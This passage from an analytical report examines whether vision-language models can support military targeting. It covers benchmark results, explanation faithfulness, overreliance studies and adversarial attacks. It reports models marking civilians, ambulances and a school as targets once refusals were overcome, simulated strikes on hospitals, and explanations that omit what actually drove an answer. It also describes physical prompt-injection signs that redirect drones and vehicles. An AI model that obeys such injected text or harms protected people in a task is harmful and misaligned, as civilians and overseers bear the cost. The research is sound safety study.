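Radar images are even less familiar to a model trained on web photographs. With extra training, Ramirez and colleagues got a VLM to identify fine details of vehicles in radar images with 98% accuracy. Their images date from 1995 and 1996. For each of the 11 types of target, the training and test images showed the same object, with the radar looking down at 15 degrees instead of 17 for the test. The model may therefore have learned to recognise one particular T-72, and the test can't show whether it would recognise another. The images also came from two sites, and some types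 were photographed at only one of them, so the background could have given clues. Ramirez and colleagues warn that such problems can make results misleading. A related system, *SAR-RAG* (2026), improves recognition by fetching known radar examples for the model to compare with the new image.

The broadest military test, *RRS-10K* (Lai, Qi and colleagues, 2026), comes mainly from China's National University of Defense Technology. It tested 43 VLMs with questions about 10,738 satellite and aerial images of military scenes. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had the best average score, 71.4%, but scores varied enormously between tasks.

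| Task | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Phi-3-Vision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naming the main type of site | 81.7% | 61.0% | 58.0% | 33.1% |
| Counting objects | 59.3% | 59.3% | 36.9% | 41.6% |
| Locating a described object | 0% | 49.9% | 25.8% | 0.4% |
| Saying what a site is used for | 66.7% | 39.7% | 40.9% | 26.7% |
| Civilian, military or dual-use | 87.4% | 30.3% | 49.9% | 96.8% |
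| Spotting changes between images | 87.4% | 94.4% | 86.3% | 71.7% |

Some of these scores need careful interpretation. Gemini 3 Flash is a capable model, and its score of zero may be partly due to the format in which it writes coordinates. GPT-5.4 located objects best, but it had also drafted the object descriptions, which people then checked.

Classifying a site as civilian, military or dual-use is the task closest to the law, and its scores are the oddest. Phi-3-Vision came top with 96.8%, although it did badly at identifying what the same kinds of site were used for. This is probably because nearly all the images show military scenes, so a model that always answered "military" would score very well. GPT-5.4 may have lost marks by calling ports and airports dual-use, a classification a lawyer might well defend. A useful test would need about as many civilian sites as military ones.

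The most encouraging scores are for spotting changes between images, the kind of check that might have saved the school in Minab.

### Ambulances, surrendering soldiers and a school

In November 2026, the evaluation company Vals AI tested models on a task closer to the hard part of targeting. The exercises in its *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) covered 14 models from eight developers, including some of the newest. Vals AI built a 3D scene of a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine, with trenches, villages, soldiers, civilians, journalists, medics and ambulances. It placed almost 200 camera views in the scene and asked models to mark military targets in images from attack and observation drones. The models often marked civilians, ambulances, and soldiers who were surrendering or incapacitated.

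Another exercise used real satellite images of Minab from 2024 and 2025, before the American strike. Many models marked the school as a target. According to EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 69% of 32 trials. Three OpenAI models never did when the researchers asked plainly, but they may not have recognised the school, since a model that declines the task also leaves it unmarked. The researchers easily overcame refusals, and the same three models then marked the school in 28% to 41% of trials.

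These results are alarming, but they don't measure accuracy. Vals AI states that it did not evaluate targeting accuracy, compliance with the law of armed conflict, or performance in real American military workflows. It tested whether models would take part at all, and it didn't ask them to decide on strikes. The most quoted numbers measure that willingness. *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds* (Terrill, 2026) reports that about half of the models identified targets as soon as the researchers asked. *You Can Trick Claude Into Drone Striking Civilians and Wounded Soldiers* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 each marked at least one target in 71% of drone images, while GPT-6 Astra did so in 6%. These percentages don't depend on what was marked, so a model that marked only ambulances could score the same as one that marked only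 tanks.

An accuracy test would need the correct answer for every object in every image, and a count of both the targets each model missed and the protected people it marked. The 32 Minab trials also repeat one site, so they show how consistently a model treats that school but are much weaker evidence of how it treats schools in general.

The exercises are evidence against Albergotti's view that AI would be unlikely to make the mistake at Minab. A model working from the satellite picture can evidently make it quite often. A model that also searched the internet would probably do better, but that is a separate question.

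Vals AI also ran a simulated survey in which models reported whether people were visible below a drone. A strike followed each positive report, and the models then saw an image of the result. Most continued the survey after seeing casualties. Kimi K3.1 Pro noted in its reasoning that people were lying on the ground, then correctly reported that there were people below. These people were probably wounded or dead, which was the most important fact legally, but the reply format had no place for it and the model didn't raise it.

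Answers like these could do harm even where models are too slow to guide a weapon. Vals AI warns that people could use the models to label large amounts of battlefield footage to train faster targeting software. If the labels included ambulances, the new software would learn to look for ambulances.

### Choosing a hospital by name

A model that marks an ambulance as a target may have mistaken it for an army truck, or it may have recognised the ambulance and marked it anyway. Text simulations rule out the first explanation because the text identifies each target.

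In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated conflicts in which language models played the nations at war. In each of 14 turns, each nation chose three actions from a list of 30. Fifteen of the 30 were strikes: five on military targets, five on dual-use targets such as power stations and railway stations, and five on civilian targets, including a hospital, a refugee camp and a religious gathering.

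| Model | Civilian strikes per simulation | 95% interval | Simulations with at least one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-3.1 | 3.47 | 2.03 to 4.91 | about two thirds |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 | 0.41 to 2.59 | about one third |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.90 | 0.11 to 1.69 | about one sixth |

The intervals are wide, and only the difference between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini 2.5 is statistically significant. Strikes on dual-use targets were much more common, at around 15 to 17 per simulation for every model. The models also chose strikes with higher expected civilian deaths as the conflicts went on. Drinkall estimated these deaths for each civilian and dual-use target from real attacks, and the average for the chosen strikes rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

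Drinkall concedes that a list with so many strikes on it may have encouraged aggression. The models are also old, and none had been adapted for military use, so the rates themselves don't matter much. But the failure is the same kind as Gemma3-4B's, with much worse consequences. The models had perfect information about what these targets were when they chose them, so better cameras would not have changed their choices.

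### Answers from expectation

Newer VLMs still sometimes answer from expectation and neglect the picture. The sixteen models that Alzahrani and colleagues tested on pictures with an unusual number of parts included two commercial models from 2026, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 was the best of all on normal pictures, at 96.9%, and fell to 47.5% on the altered ones. The best score on altered pictures was 64.6%, from the open model Gemma 4 31B. (The tests did not include the still newer models that Vals AI used.)

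Warning the models helped little. When Alzahrani and colleagues told them that some images had been altered and that they should count only what they saw, average accuracy on the altered images rose by 4.3 points, to 53.8%. Letting four of the models reason before answering added about four points. People scored 97.5% without any warning, but that figure uses the majority answer of 25 people per image, so it overstates how accurate one person would be.

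The models gave the normal number of parts about two thirds of the time when the researchers had removed one, and roughly a quarter to a third of the time when the researchers had added one.

*Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) found the same pattern with other pictures. When asked whether something was present, GPT-5 was right 97.1% of the time on the original images and 57.7% of the time on images edited to contradict expectations. Its counting accuracy fell from 93.2% to 15.1%. On industrial images, however, it did better on the edited versions than on the originals. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) offers a partial remedy by putting worked examples in the prompt that tie the answer to what is visible. This works less well when the examples are few or have similar answers, and armed forces may not have many examples of unusual situations.

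Reliance on expectation also makes benchmark scores hard to trust. Asadi and colleagues removed the images from six widely used tests of visual understanding. Four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy on average, because they could infer many answers from the wording of the questions. The researchers also trained a small text-only model to answer questions about chest X-rays, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. So a model's score on a military benchmark may not show how well it reads images unless the benchmark has also been run without them.

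Yet background knowledge also makes the best models good at some kinds of context. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) describes a test in which models had to locate 6,000 photographs without searching. The best, Claude Mythos Preview, had a median error of 37 km. The top players of GeoGuessr, a similar game, have a median error of 151 km, though on different pictures. In one case, two weaker models mistook a pub for a more famous one in New Zealand because of its name, while the stronger Mythos 5 used other clues and correctly placed it in Cape Town.

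The models can reason from context, and here they do it better than most people could, despite their errors with four-eared rabbits. The problem for targeting is that they are most reliable when a scene fits the patterns in their training data, and a farmer loading pipes in a war zone may not fit them.

### When lawful targets are rare

Even a very accurate model produces mostly false alarms if the thing it looks for is rare. In an invented example, a model examines 10,000 objects in a district, 2% of which are lawful targets. It flags 99% of the lawful targets (its sensitivity) and correctly ignores 95% of everything else (its specificity).

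| | Lawful targets | Everything else | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Objects | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |
| Objects the model flags | 198 | 490 | 688 |

Only 198 of the 688 alarms are correct, which is 29%. With b for the share of lawful targets, the general formula is

share of alarms that are correct = (sensitivity × b) / (sensitivity × b + (1 − specificity) × (1 − b))

The model in this example gives the right answer for 95% of all objects, and a supplier could truthfully advertise that figure. But for an officer who sees only the alarms, more than two-thirds of them would be false.

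The result depends heavily on where the model is used. If half of the objects were lawful targets, as they might be on a front line that civilians have left, 95% of the same model's alarms would be correct. This is a good argument for the ICRC's proposal to keep autonomous weapons away from civilians, even if the models are accurate. It also means that test scores from one place don't apply to another. Working armour made up 20 of the 55 clips in the Carnegie Mellon study, a far higher share than on an ordinary road.

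For 90% of the alarms in the invented district to be correct, the model could flag only about 22 of the 9,800 other objects, a specificity of about 99.8%. Showing that the model is this specific would take more than 1,600 test images of non-targets with no false alarms. Classifying 15 out of 15 non-targets correctly is compatible with a specificity of 78%, at which only about 8% of the alarms would be correct.

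A second check with the same error rates would raise the share of correct alarms from 29% to 89%, but only if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first.

### What no public test has measured

No public test compares a VLM with trained military analysts on the same scenes. Existing comparisons with people involve online volunteers counting ears, players of a geography game, and radiologists. The one closest to surveillance tests whether models can follow a vehicle from one camera to another. *Front-to-Back* (Mots'oehli and Babeli, 2026) used 500 cases from South African roads in which a vehicle left the view of a front camera and reappeared in a rear one. Twenty-five people picked the right vehicle 94.0% of the time and were substantially more reliable than any of the seven VLMs. Drone crews routinely lose a vehicle and have to find it again, but this test used ordinary roads and people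 who weren't analysts.

The missing comparison matters because "well enough" in the capacity premise has no fixed meaning. Every model falls short of perfection, as did the drone crew in Uruzgan. Some models might already match a tired analyst at the end of a shift on some tasks, but nobody can say which. Armed forces may have run such comparisons, but secret results do little to settle a public argument.

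The tests have other gaps that are just as large. The Carnegie Mellon study used only a single frame from each clip, whereas intentions usually become clear over minutes or hours. Vals AI included surrendering soldiers in its scenes but didn't measure how often models recognised a surrender. None of these tests shows whether models are right more often when they write "probably" about a target than when they write "possibly", or how often they answer that the picture doesn't show enough to decide.

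Some of this would be simple to fix with money and access to footage, but testing how well a model judges people's status is harder. A tester can find out afterwards whether an object was a tank, whereas the status of people killed in a strike often remains unknown, as it did for most of the dead in the Pakistan data that Suchman cites. If a model judges the status of a man beside a truck, there may never be a correct answer to score it against.

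## Do the models' explanations help a human to judge?

When nobody can score a model's answer, an officer may still be able to examine the reasons it gives. A VLM will write reasons for any answer, right or wrong. Whether they help depends on how closely they reflect what produced the answer and on what people do after reading them. Researchers have tested both, mostly outside the armed forces.

### Plausible and faithful

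Suppose a VLM examines the picture of the man beside the truck and writes, "Probable fighter: weapon visible." This explanation is plausible, because a weapon would be a reason to call someone a probable fighter. It is faithful only if the apparent weapon led the model to its answer. The model's prompt mentions earlier attacks on that road, and the model might have based its answer on the location instead, in which case it would have called any man there a fighter.

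Reading the explanation more carefully won't reveal which of these happened. An analyst could find out by editing the picture and asking again.

| Picture | Answer if the weapon drove it | Answer if the location drove it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Long object, farm road | Fighter | Fighter |
| No object, farm road | Not a fighter | Fighter |
| Long object, supermarket car park | Fighter | Not a fighter |

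A faithful explanation can still be false. If the model relied on a "rifle" that was really a pipe, its explanation is faithful and wrong. And if the man does have a rifle but the model ignored it, the explanation is true and unfaithful. The second case sounds harmless, but the same model will probably write "weapon visible" about the next farmer on that road. (Whether it matters morally that a killing is done for the right reason is a separate question.)

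The example is realistic. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) measured how much 18 VLMs relied on the surroundings when asked about an object. Models that relied more on the surroundings also tended to report more objects that weren't there when shown ordinary photographs.

### Planting a cue

The usual test of faithfulness is to plant a hint in a question, keep the cases where it changes the answer, and check whether the model mentions the hint. Many of these tests use reasoning models, which write out their steps before answering. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) used hints such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. According to the summary in *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026), models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, were often less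 likely to mention such hints. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that reasoning models mentioned hints significantly more often than other models.

The choice of hint may explain some of this disagreement. In *Lie to Me* (2026), models acknowledged on average between 39.8% (Seed-1.6-Flash) and 74.6% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of the hints that had influenced them. But one model, Qwen3.5-27B, acknowledged 96.4% of hints involving the grader and only 24.2% of those that invited it to agree with the user. A model's average rate is therefore a poor guide to whether it will acknowledge a particular influence.

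Images add influences that are harder to put into words. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, asked models which of two objects in a picture was closer to the camera. They made two versions of each of 100 questions, one with a cue that favoured the right answer and one with a cue that favoured the wrong answer. Some cues were written hints. Others were visual, such as a thicker box around one object or a swap of left and right. Reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning often mentioned the written hints, but almost never the thickness of the box or the position of the objects. The remaining models mentioned practically none of the cues. (The commercial models in this test, Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini, have since been superseded.)

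Balasubramanian and colleagues also used photographs with no planted cue. When the models sorted birds into water birds and land birds, every model's explanations cited the background as an influence at significant rates. When the models judged whether a celebrity was blond, the person's gender affected their answers, but none of their explanations mentioned it. The researchers suspect that explanations include an influence when relying on it seems reasonable.

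If that pattern holds in targeting, a model might well mention the farm road, which an officer could consider relevant, but it would be less likely to mention that it had treated the man as a fighter because of his sex and age. In Uruzgan, that was the assumption the commander most needed someone to point out. Hair colour is very different from targeting, though, and no public study has run this test on military images.

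### Mentioning a cue and resisting it

A model that mentions every influence on its answer may still follow the bad ones. In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B to name the colours of polygons and kept 50 scenes that it got right without any cue. They then added marks to the image suggesting a wrong colour, and in a further version also added a written hint suggesting the same one.

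| Cues for the wrong answer | Chose the wrong answer | Chose it without mentioning any cue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marks in the image | 44 of 50 (88%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |
| Marks and a written hint | 49 of 50 (98%) | 6 of 50 (12%) |

An auditor who counted only unacknowledged errors would conclude that the model had improved greatly, even though it was wrong more often. In 35 of the 49 errors in the second row, the explanation mentioned the written hint but not the marks.

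Asking the model to be more open did not fix this. On 40 of the polygon scenes, the researchers told the model to list its visual evidence and acknowledge any cues. The unacknowledged errors fell from six to none, but the model still chose the wrong colour 39 times. In another version, the hint came with a warning that it might be incorrect. The model then mentioned the hint far more often but made just as many errors.

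Qwen2.5-VL is an old model, and its successor, Qwen3.5-9B, did better. It followed the marks in only 8 of 48 scenes, and in 24 when the written hint was there too. Still, an officer who reads a sentence such as "an earlier analyst labelled this a launcher" learns only that the label was in the model's input, not whether the model discounted the label or simply repeated it.

### Editing the evidence a model cites

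Another kind of test treats the explanation as accurate and changes whatever it cites. *EDCT-Bench* (Ding, Vasa and colleagues, 2026) used 300 pictures and questions about everyday scenes, driving and spatial relations. A VLM answered and explained its answer. Software then picked a feature cited in the explanation, edited it in the picture, checked the edit, and asked the question again.

A model can pass without changing its answer. If the headlights are edited out of an image of a car, the model can still call it a car, because it is still recognisable as one, but the new explanation must not cite the headlights. One model identified a racket by its strings and still cited them after the editor had replaced them with a solid surface.

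The best of six models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was consistent with the edited pictures 60% of the time, and the others 44% to 57%. Google has since replaced that model too. The scores depend partly on which language model judges consistency, and Gemini's fell to about 54% with a different judge. Ding and colleagues caution that only failures are informative, since a pass just shows that these particular edits exposed no inconsistency.

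*Counterfactual Tests* takes a more statistical approach. Its researchers removed one object from each of several thousand pictures and measured how far the model's answer probabilities moved:

shift = ½ Σ_k | p_k − q_k |

Here p_k and q_k are the probabilities of answer k before and after the edit. A shift of 0 means the object made no difference, and 1 means the probabilities changed completely. If explanations were faithful, models would tend to mention the objects that caused large shifts.

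The models' explanations only weakly reflected which objects affected their answers. Across eight open models and two datasets, the average correlation between an object's effect and its mention was 0.26 to 0.30 when the model explained itself after answering. It was only 0.13 to 0.20 when the model reasoned first, which is surprising because reasoning that comes before an answer can influence it. Even a correlation of 0.30 means that an object's effect accounts for about 9% of the variation in whether the model mentions it.

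A pass-or-fail version of the test gave the same models scores of 86% to 96%. These scores are less reassuring than they look, because a model could fail only if removing the object changed its top answer, which seldom happened. A buyer relying on a "faithfulness score" would need to know which kind of test produced it.

Some explanations can't be tested by editing the picture because they cite nothing in it. *SpatiaLab* (2026) reports a model that explained a tilted shelf as the result of an earthquake. "Preparing an ambush" would be a similar explanation for a man standing beside a truck.

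### When the machine disagrees

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) put participants in roughly the position of an officer who thinks the man in a picture is a farmer when the model calls him a fighter. Participants saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to identify which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed, and they answered again before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot had warned them that it could make mistakes, and its advice was in fact random.

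| | 135 students | 423 people online |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Accuracy of first identifications | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot's agreement was just as meaningless, but it raised people's confidence by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. Participants were somewhat more reluctant to change an identification from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian. How humanlike the robot was made little difference. People deferred 67.9% of the time to a humanlike robot that talked and gestured, and 65.1% of the time to a machine that displayed its answer in a text box.

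Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that this was a memory test that involved no soldiers and did not resemble real targeting procedures. It is also debatable whether all of the participants' deference was overreliance, which means accepting a machine's output when the available evidence should have led a person to reject it. Participants were unsure of their own answers, rating their confidence at about 55 out of 100 on average, and nobody told them whether the robot had been right, so deferring to it wasn't obviously foolish. But an officer watching a blurred video may be just as unsure, and may never find out how often the model was right.

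*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a much larger experiment, in which 9,000 adults in nine countries had seven or ten seconds to identify each aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. An AI system or a human analyst then offered advice, which was right or wrong at random. People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. This figure isn't comparable with Holbrook's 58% and 67%, because it includes rounds in which the advice matched their first answer and gave them no reason to change.

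People with a moderate background in AI changed their answers after AI advice most often. They did so 25% of the time, compared with about 20% for people with the least background and 16% for those with the most. Less skilled people also changed their answers more often. Those who got none of the practice aircraft right did so more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got every one right. Changing an answer isn't always a mistake, since some of the advice was correct.

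### Cadets and the public

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin repeated the aircraft experiment with 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 young, university-educated members of the public from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets changed their answers to follow wrong advice in 3.9% of trials, and the public did so in 9.0%. If we count only trials with wrong advice and adjust for differences between the groups, the rates are 8.3% and 18.2%.

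Kahn and colleagues suggest that training may explain the gap, though they can't prove it. The cadets were also better at the task (77% correct in practice, against 52%), but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for this.

They also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials, nearly the same rate as the public. This figure probably overstates their algorithm aversion, the tendency to disregard a trustworthy machine. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four rounds out of nine, there would be about 524 trials with AI advice. The analysis includes 516, nearly all of them, so it seems to count cadets who were right the first time, agreed with the correct advice and had nothing to change.

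The low rate of wrong switches is more reliable, but it comes only from rounds in which people could check the advice against a guide to the aircraft's features. Kahn and colleagues left the harder rounds out of this comparison because the picture completely hid one of those features. They also couldn't measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because a machine raised no alarm. Before the Minab strike, some staff reportedly believed that Maven would flag outdated intelligence, which could lead to errors of that kind.

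People may treat moral advice differently. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advice on ethical decisions in the military, participants often questioned whether a machine could understand morality, and none reported following its advice blindly. These self-reports may not match behaviour. Even if they do, an officer who would reject a model's verdict on whether to strike might accept "weapon visible" without question, because it looks like a simple observation.

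### Do written reasons make people more careful?

In principle, a model's explanations give people a chance to catch its mistakes. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 308 people who answered difficult factual questions with help from a language model. The experiment varied whether the model's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it included links to sources.

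| What came with the answer | People agreed when it was right | People agreed when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The first row looks odd because Kim and colleagues deliberately picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people more likely to agree with the model, whether it was right or wrong. People agreed with right answers more often than with wrong ones only when there were links, yet 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one.

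Explanations also made people less likely to say they would follow up on a wrong answer. When a wrong answer came alone, 65.3% said they would probably ask a follow-up question, compared with 27.6% when it came with an explanation. An officer who would have questioned the label "probable fighter" on its own might not question it when it came with a reason.

Three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Most people still accepted a wrong answer when its own explanation disproved it, though agreement was lower, at 69.7% compared with 83.3% for consistent wrong explanations.

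What people do before and after reading also seems to matter. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) followed 77 people as they worked with a language model that researchers had supplied with plausible misinformation. The people whose work contained the least misinformation tended to read the task carefully at the start, verify the model's response and then work more independently. Those who were misled most kept going back to the response. This fits Sharkey's argument that a person needs to deliberate about a target before a machine makes a suggestion, though it doesn't prove that careful reading caused the difference.

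### The case for explanations

These results don't show that officers would be better off without explanations. Without one, an officer often gets only a label and a confidence score, such as "fighter, 0.87", with nothing to check. An explanation such as "weapon visible, in his right hand" points the officer to a specific part of the picture. In Uruzgan, anyone who asked for the facts behind the word "flanking" could have checked it against the vehicles' heading and distance from the team.

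Explanations can also expose a failure that the answer alone would not show. In the Carnegie Mellon test, Gemma3-4B chose a truck as its target and justified the choice by citing a tank that wasn't there. Without that explanation, the choice might have passed for an ordinary error of judgment. Balasubramanian and colleagues found that models sometimes reasoned correctly towards one answer and then abruptly gave another, which is a related warning sign. Unfortunately, this sign was less common when the misleading cue was visual.

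A single score also combines different kinds of uncertainty. A model's confidence might be very high that an image shows a man and a truck, lower that the objects are rifles rather than pipes, and lower still about what the man intends to do. A written explanation can separate these. An officer who reads "long objects, possibly irrigation pipes" has a reason to wait that a score of 0.87 does not provide. The wording may be poorly calibrated, but it shows the officer that the objects still need to be identified.

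The argument that explanations help later review is even stronger. The military had kept the messages from Uruzgan, so General McHale's investigators could trace how mentions of the children disappeared from them. If armed forces store a model's explanations, investigators can see what an officer read before approving a strike and ask whether a reasonable commander would have accepted it. This works even if the explanation was unfaithful, because the investigators are examining the officer's decision.

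Finding out why the software went wrong is harder. If investigators accepted the explanation "weapon visible" when the location had determined the answer, engineers might train the model on more pictures of rifles and leave the real fault uncorrected. To avoid this, armed forces would have to keep the original image, the full prompt and the exact version of the model, so that investigators could edit the image and run the model again.

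### When an explanation is evidence

An explanation is evidence for a claim to the extent that the model would be less likely to write it if the claim were false. Bayes' rule expresses this in terms of odds:

odds that he is armed, after reading = odds before × P("weapon visible" if armed) / P("weapon visible" if unarmed)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of the men who stop on the farm road are armed. A model that responds mainly to the location outputs "weapon visible" for 80% of the armed men and 60% of the unarmed ones. That output should raise an officer's estimate that a man is armed from 10% to only about 13%. If the model still output those words for 80% of armed men but for just 4% of unarmed men, the estimate should rise to about 69%. The officer sees the same words in both cases, so he or she needs test results from similar scenes to know how much they should change the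 estimate.

Without such results, the officer can treat the explanation as a suggestion of what to check. Suppose an observer on the ground can see the other side of the truck, and would report a rifle for 90% of armed men and 5% of unarmed men. If the observer reports one, and the observer's errors are unrelated to the model's, the estimate rises from 13% to about 73%. The observer's report would have raised it to 67% without the model, so the explanation helped mainly by giving the observer something definite to look for.

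Checking a model's explanation works only if the claim is specific enough to turn out false, such as "a long object in his right hand" rather than "behaviour consistent with hostile intent". The check also has to use a separate source, not the same model or another screen that draws on the same database. Since the crew in Uruzgan spent hours looking for weapons, whoever checks should also look for signs that the man is a civilian.

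Checking also takes time. In Kim's experiment, people given a wrong answer without an explanation spent about 0.9 minutes on the question, or 1.4 minutes when the answer came with links. Those were trivia questions, with the source one click away. Finding a second camera or reaching someone on the ground could take much longer, and a checkable claim doesn't help an officer who can't delay the strike long enough to check it.

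Confirming one claim in a model's explanation does not confirm the others. If the observer reports that the man does have a rifle, the model was right about the object, but he may be carrying it to guard his goats.

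## Can an adversary change what the models conclude?

People under a drone often know that someone may be watching, and in a war many will want to mislead the watcher. If the man beside the truck is moving rifles, he can try to stop software from detecting the truck, put up a sign that gives the software a reason to ignore it, or make the whole scene look like farm work. Models became seriously vulnerable to such signs only when they began to read text and reason about it.

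### Patterns, words and staged scenes

The man could try to hide the truck from a detector by putting an adversarial patch on its roof. This is a printed pattern, meaningless to a person, that its designer has adjusted by computer until a particular detector stops reporting a vehicle. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, tested patches against YOLOv3, an old detector whose internal workings they fully knew. In digital images, strips laid around a car worked best, reducing the detector's score by up to 85.5% on average. With printed patches and real cars, a sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the roof worked better because it stayed visible, so an attacker who had tested only on a computer would have chosen the wrong patch.

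An adversary could paint "FARM SUPPLIES" on a vehicle's door. A detector with a fixed list of classes can't read the words, but a VLM can, and it may treat them as evidence about the load. If the words tell the VLM to ignore the vehicle, it may treat them as an instruction. Both are visual prompt injection. They exploit the model's ability to read text in images, which is useful because that text often helps answer a question about the picture. The model has no reliable way to tell whether it should believe or obey the text.

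Lu, Yin and Huang (2026), in *QuISE*, found that misleading text in pictures lowers VLMs' accuracy mainly through its meaning. Two VLMs were 57.1% accurate when answering questions about 600 pictures containing such text. Blurring, rotating or otherwise changing the text's appearance raised accuracy only to 64.6%. Removing the text or changing its meaning raised it to 86.6%, close to the 88.9% that the models scored on the original pictures. Even CLIP, which only matches pictures with labels, can mislabel an object because of a word written on it, but it cannot follow written instructions.

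The man could also lay irrigation pipes over the rifles and park a tractor nearby, which might fool a model, an analyst or a visitor on foot. Armies staged scenes long before they had computers. In 1944, a US Army unit used inflatable tanks and recorded engine noise to imitate forces that weren't there. The law of armed conflict permits such ruses, but it prohibits pretending to have protected status in order to kill, injure or capture an enemy.

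A model that reasons from context may be easier to fool with a staged scene than a simple detector, which would ignore props such as a tractor. It might also be harder to fool if it could use the lack of tracks in the mud to identify an inflatable tank. The attack studies described here don't test either possibility.

Words painted on a vehicle can also be a form of staging. "FARM SUPPLIES" might fool a human analyst as well as a model, whereas a painted order to ignore the vehicle would probably make an analyst suspicious.

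### Signs that redirect vehicles

Burbano and colleagues designed signs to mislead two older models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open model InternVL2.5 8B. In the landing task, a drone had to choose between an empty roof and a crowded one with the sign on it. In the driving task, a sign told a car to move while pedestrians were crossing in front of it. In the tracking task, a drone searched for a particular police department's patrol car, and the sign was on a different car. The researchers also printed signs for a small robotic vehicle whose path was blocked by another one.

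The table gives the share of answers that matched what the attacker wanted.

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drone landing | 0% | 72.8% | 15.5% | 66.4% |
| Driving | 6.2% | 81.8% | 29.4% | 54.7% |
| Aerial tracking | 0% | 92.0% | 14.5% | 92.5% |
| Robotic vehicle, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
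| Robotic vehicle, sign beside the route | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

The paper also reports a rate of up to 95.5% for tracking, which is higher than either result in its table. InternVL often gave the attacker's answer even without a sign, so the signs had less effect on it than the final column suggests. The signs also worked on images that the researchers hadn't used to design them. On those images, GPT-4o's rates barely changed, while InternVL's rate for tracking fell to 66.5%. In simulated flights, the drone always chose the safe roof when there was no sign, but it went to the unsafe roof in 92% of runs when that roof had a sign reading "Safe to land".

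The tracking task is the closest to targeting. The sign made GPT-4o identify a civilian car as the police car. In a war, an adversary could use the same method to make a model identify a civilian truck as military, and the people in the truck might know nothing about it.

In the robotic vehicle test, GPT-4o described the obstacle correctly and noted that moving forward could cause a collision. It then told the vehicle to proceed because the paper sign suggested it was safe. The model perceived the scene well enough but gave the sign far too much weight.

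Burbano and colleagues assume an attacker who can't touch the vehicle or inspect the model's internals. The attacker does know the task, the general scene and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), and can test signs on the model beforehand. This preparation matters because many obvious signs failed. Armed forces would presumably keep their system prompts secret, although prompts can leak and an enemy can recover a crashed drone.

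In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) assumed an attacker who knows little more than the system's name and doesn't know what the user will ask. They tested ten models, all now old. Their signs succeeded more than 70% of the time in most cases in simulation, and 80% to 98% of the time across six models on a real ground vehicle. They counted any reply containing the attacker's chosen word as a success, so some successes may have been replies that only mentioned the word.

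The signs worked much less well when they appeared small in the image. In a simulated city, GPT-4o followed the sign 92% of the time when the object carrying it filled 13% of the image, 84% at 5%, and only 8% at 3%. In an image 1,024 pixels square, 3% is a square about 177 pixels on each side, and a whole truck may take up less than that in a wide drone shot. An operator who zoomed in on a suspicious truck would make a sign on it more effective.

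### Notes beside the baskets

Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, photographed a table with plastic fruit and vegetables, three coloured baskets and a printed note. They gave the photographs to three models and asked each to plan a robot arm's next move. They tested 20 misleading notes and one harmless greeting, each with three layouts and three wordings of the command, and ran every combination ten times per model, for 5,670 trials. No robot carried out the plans.

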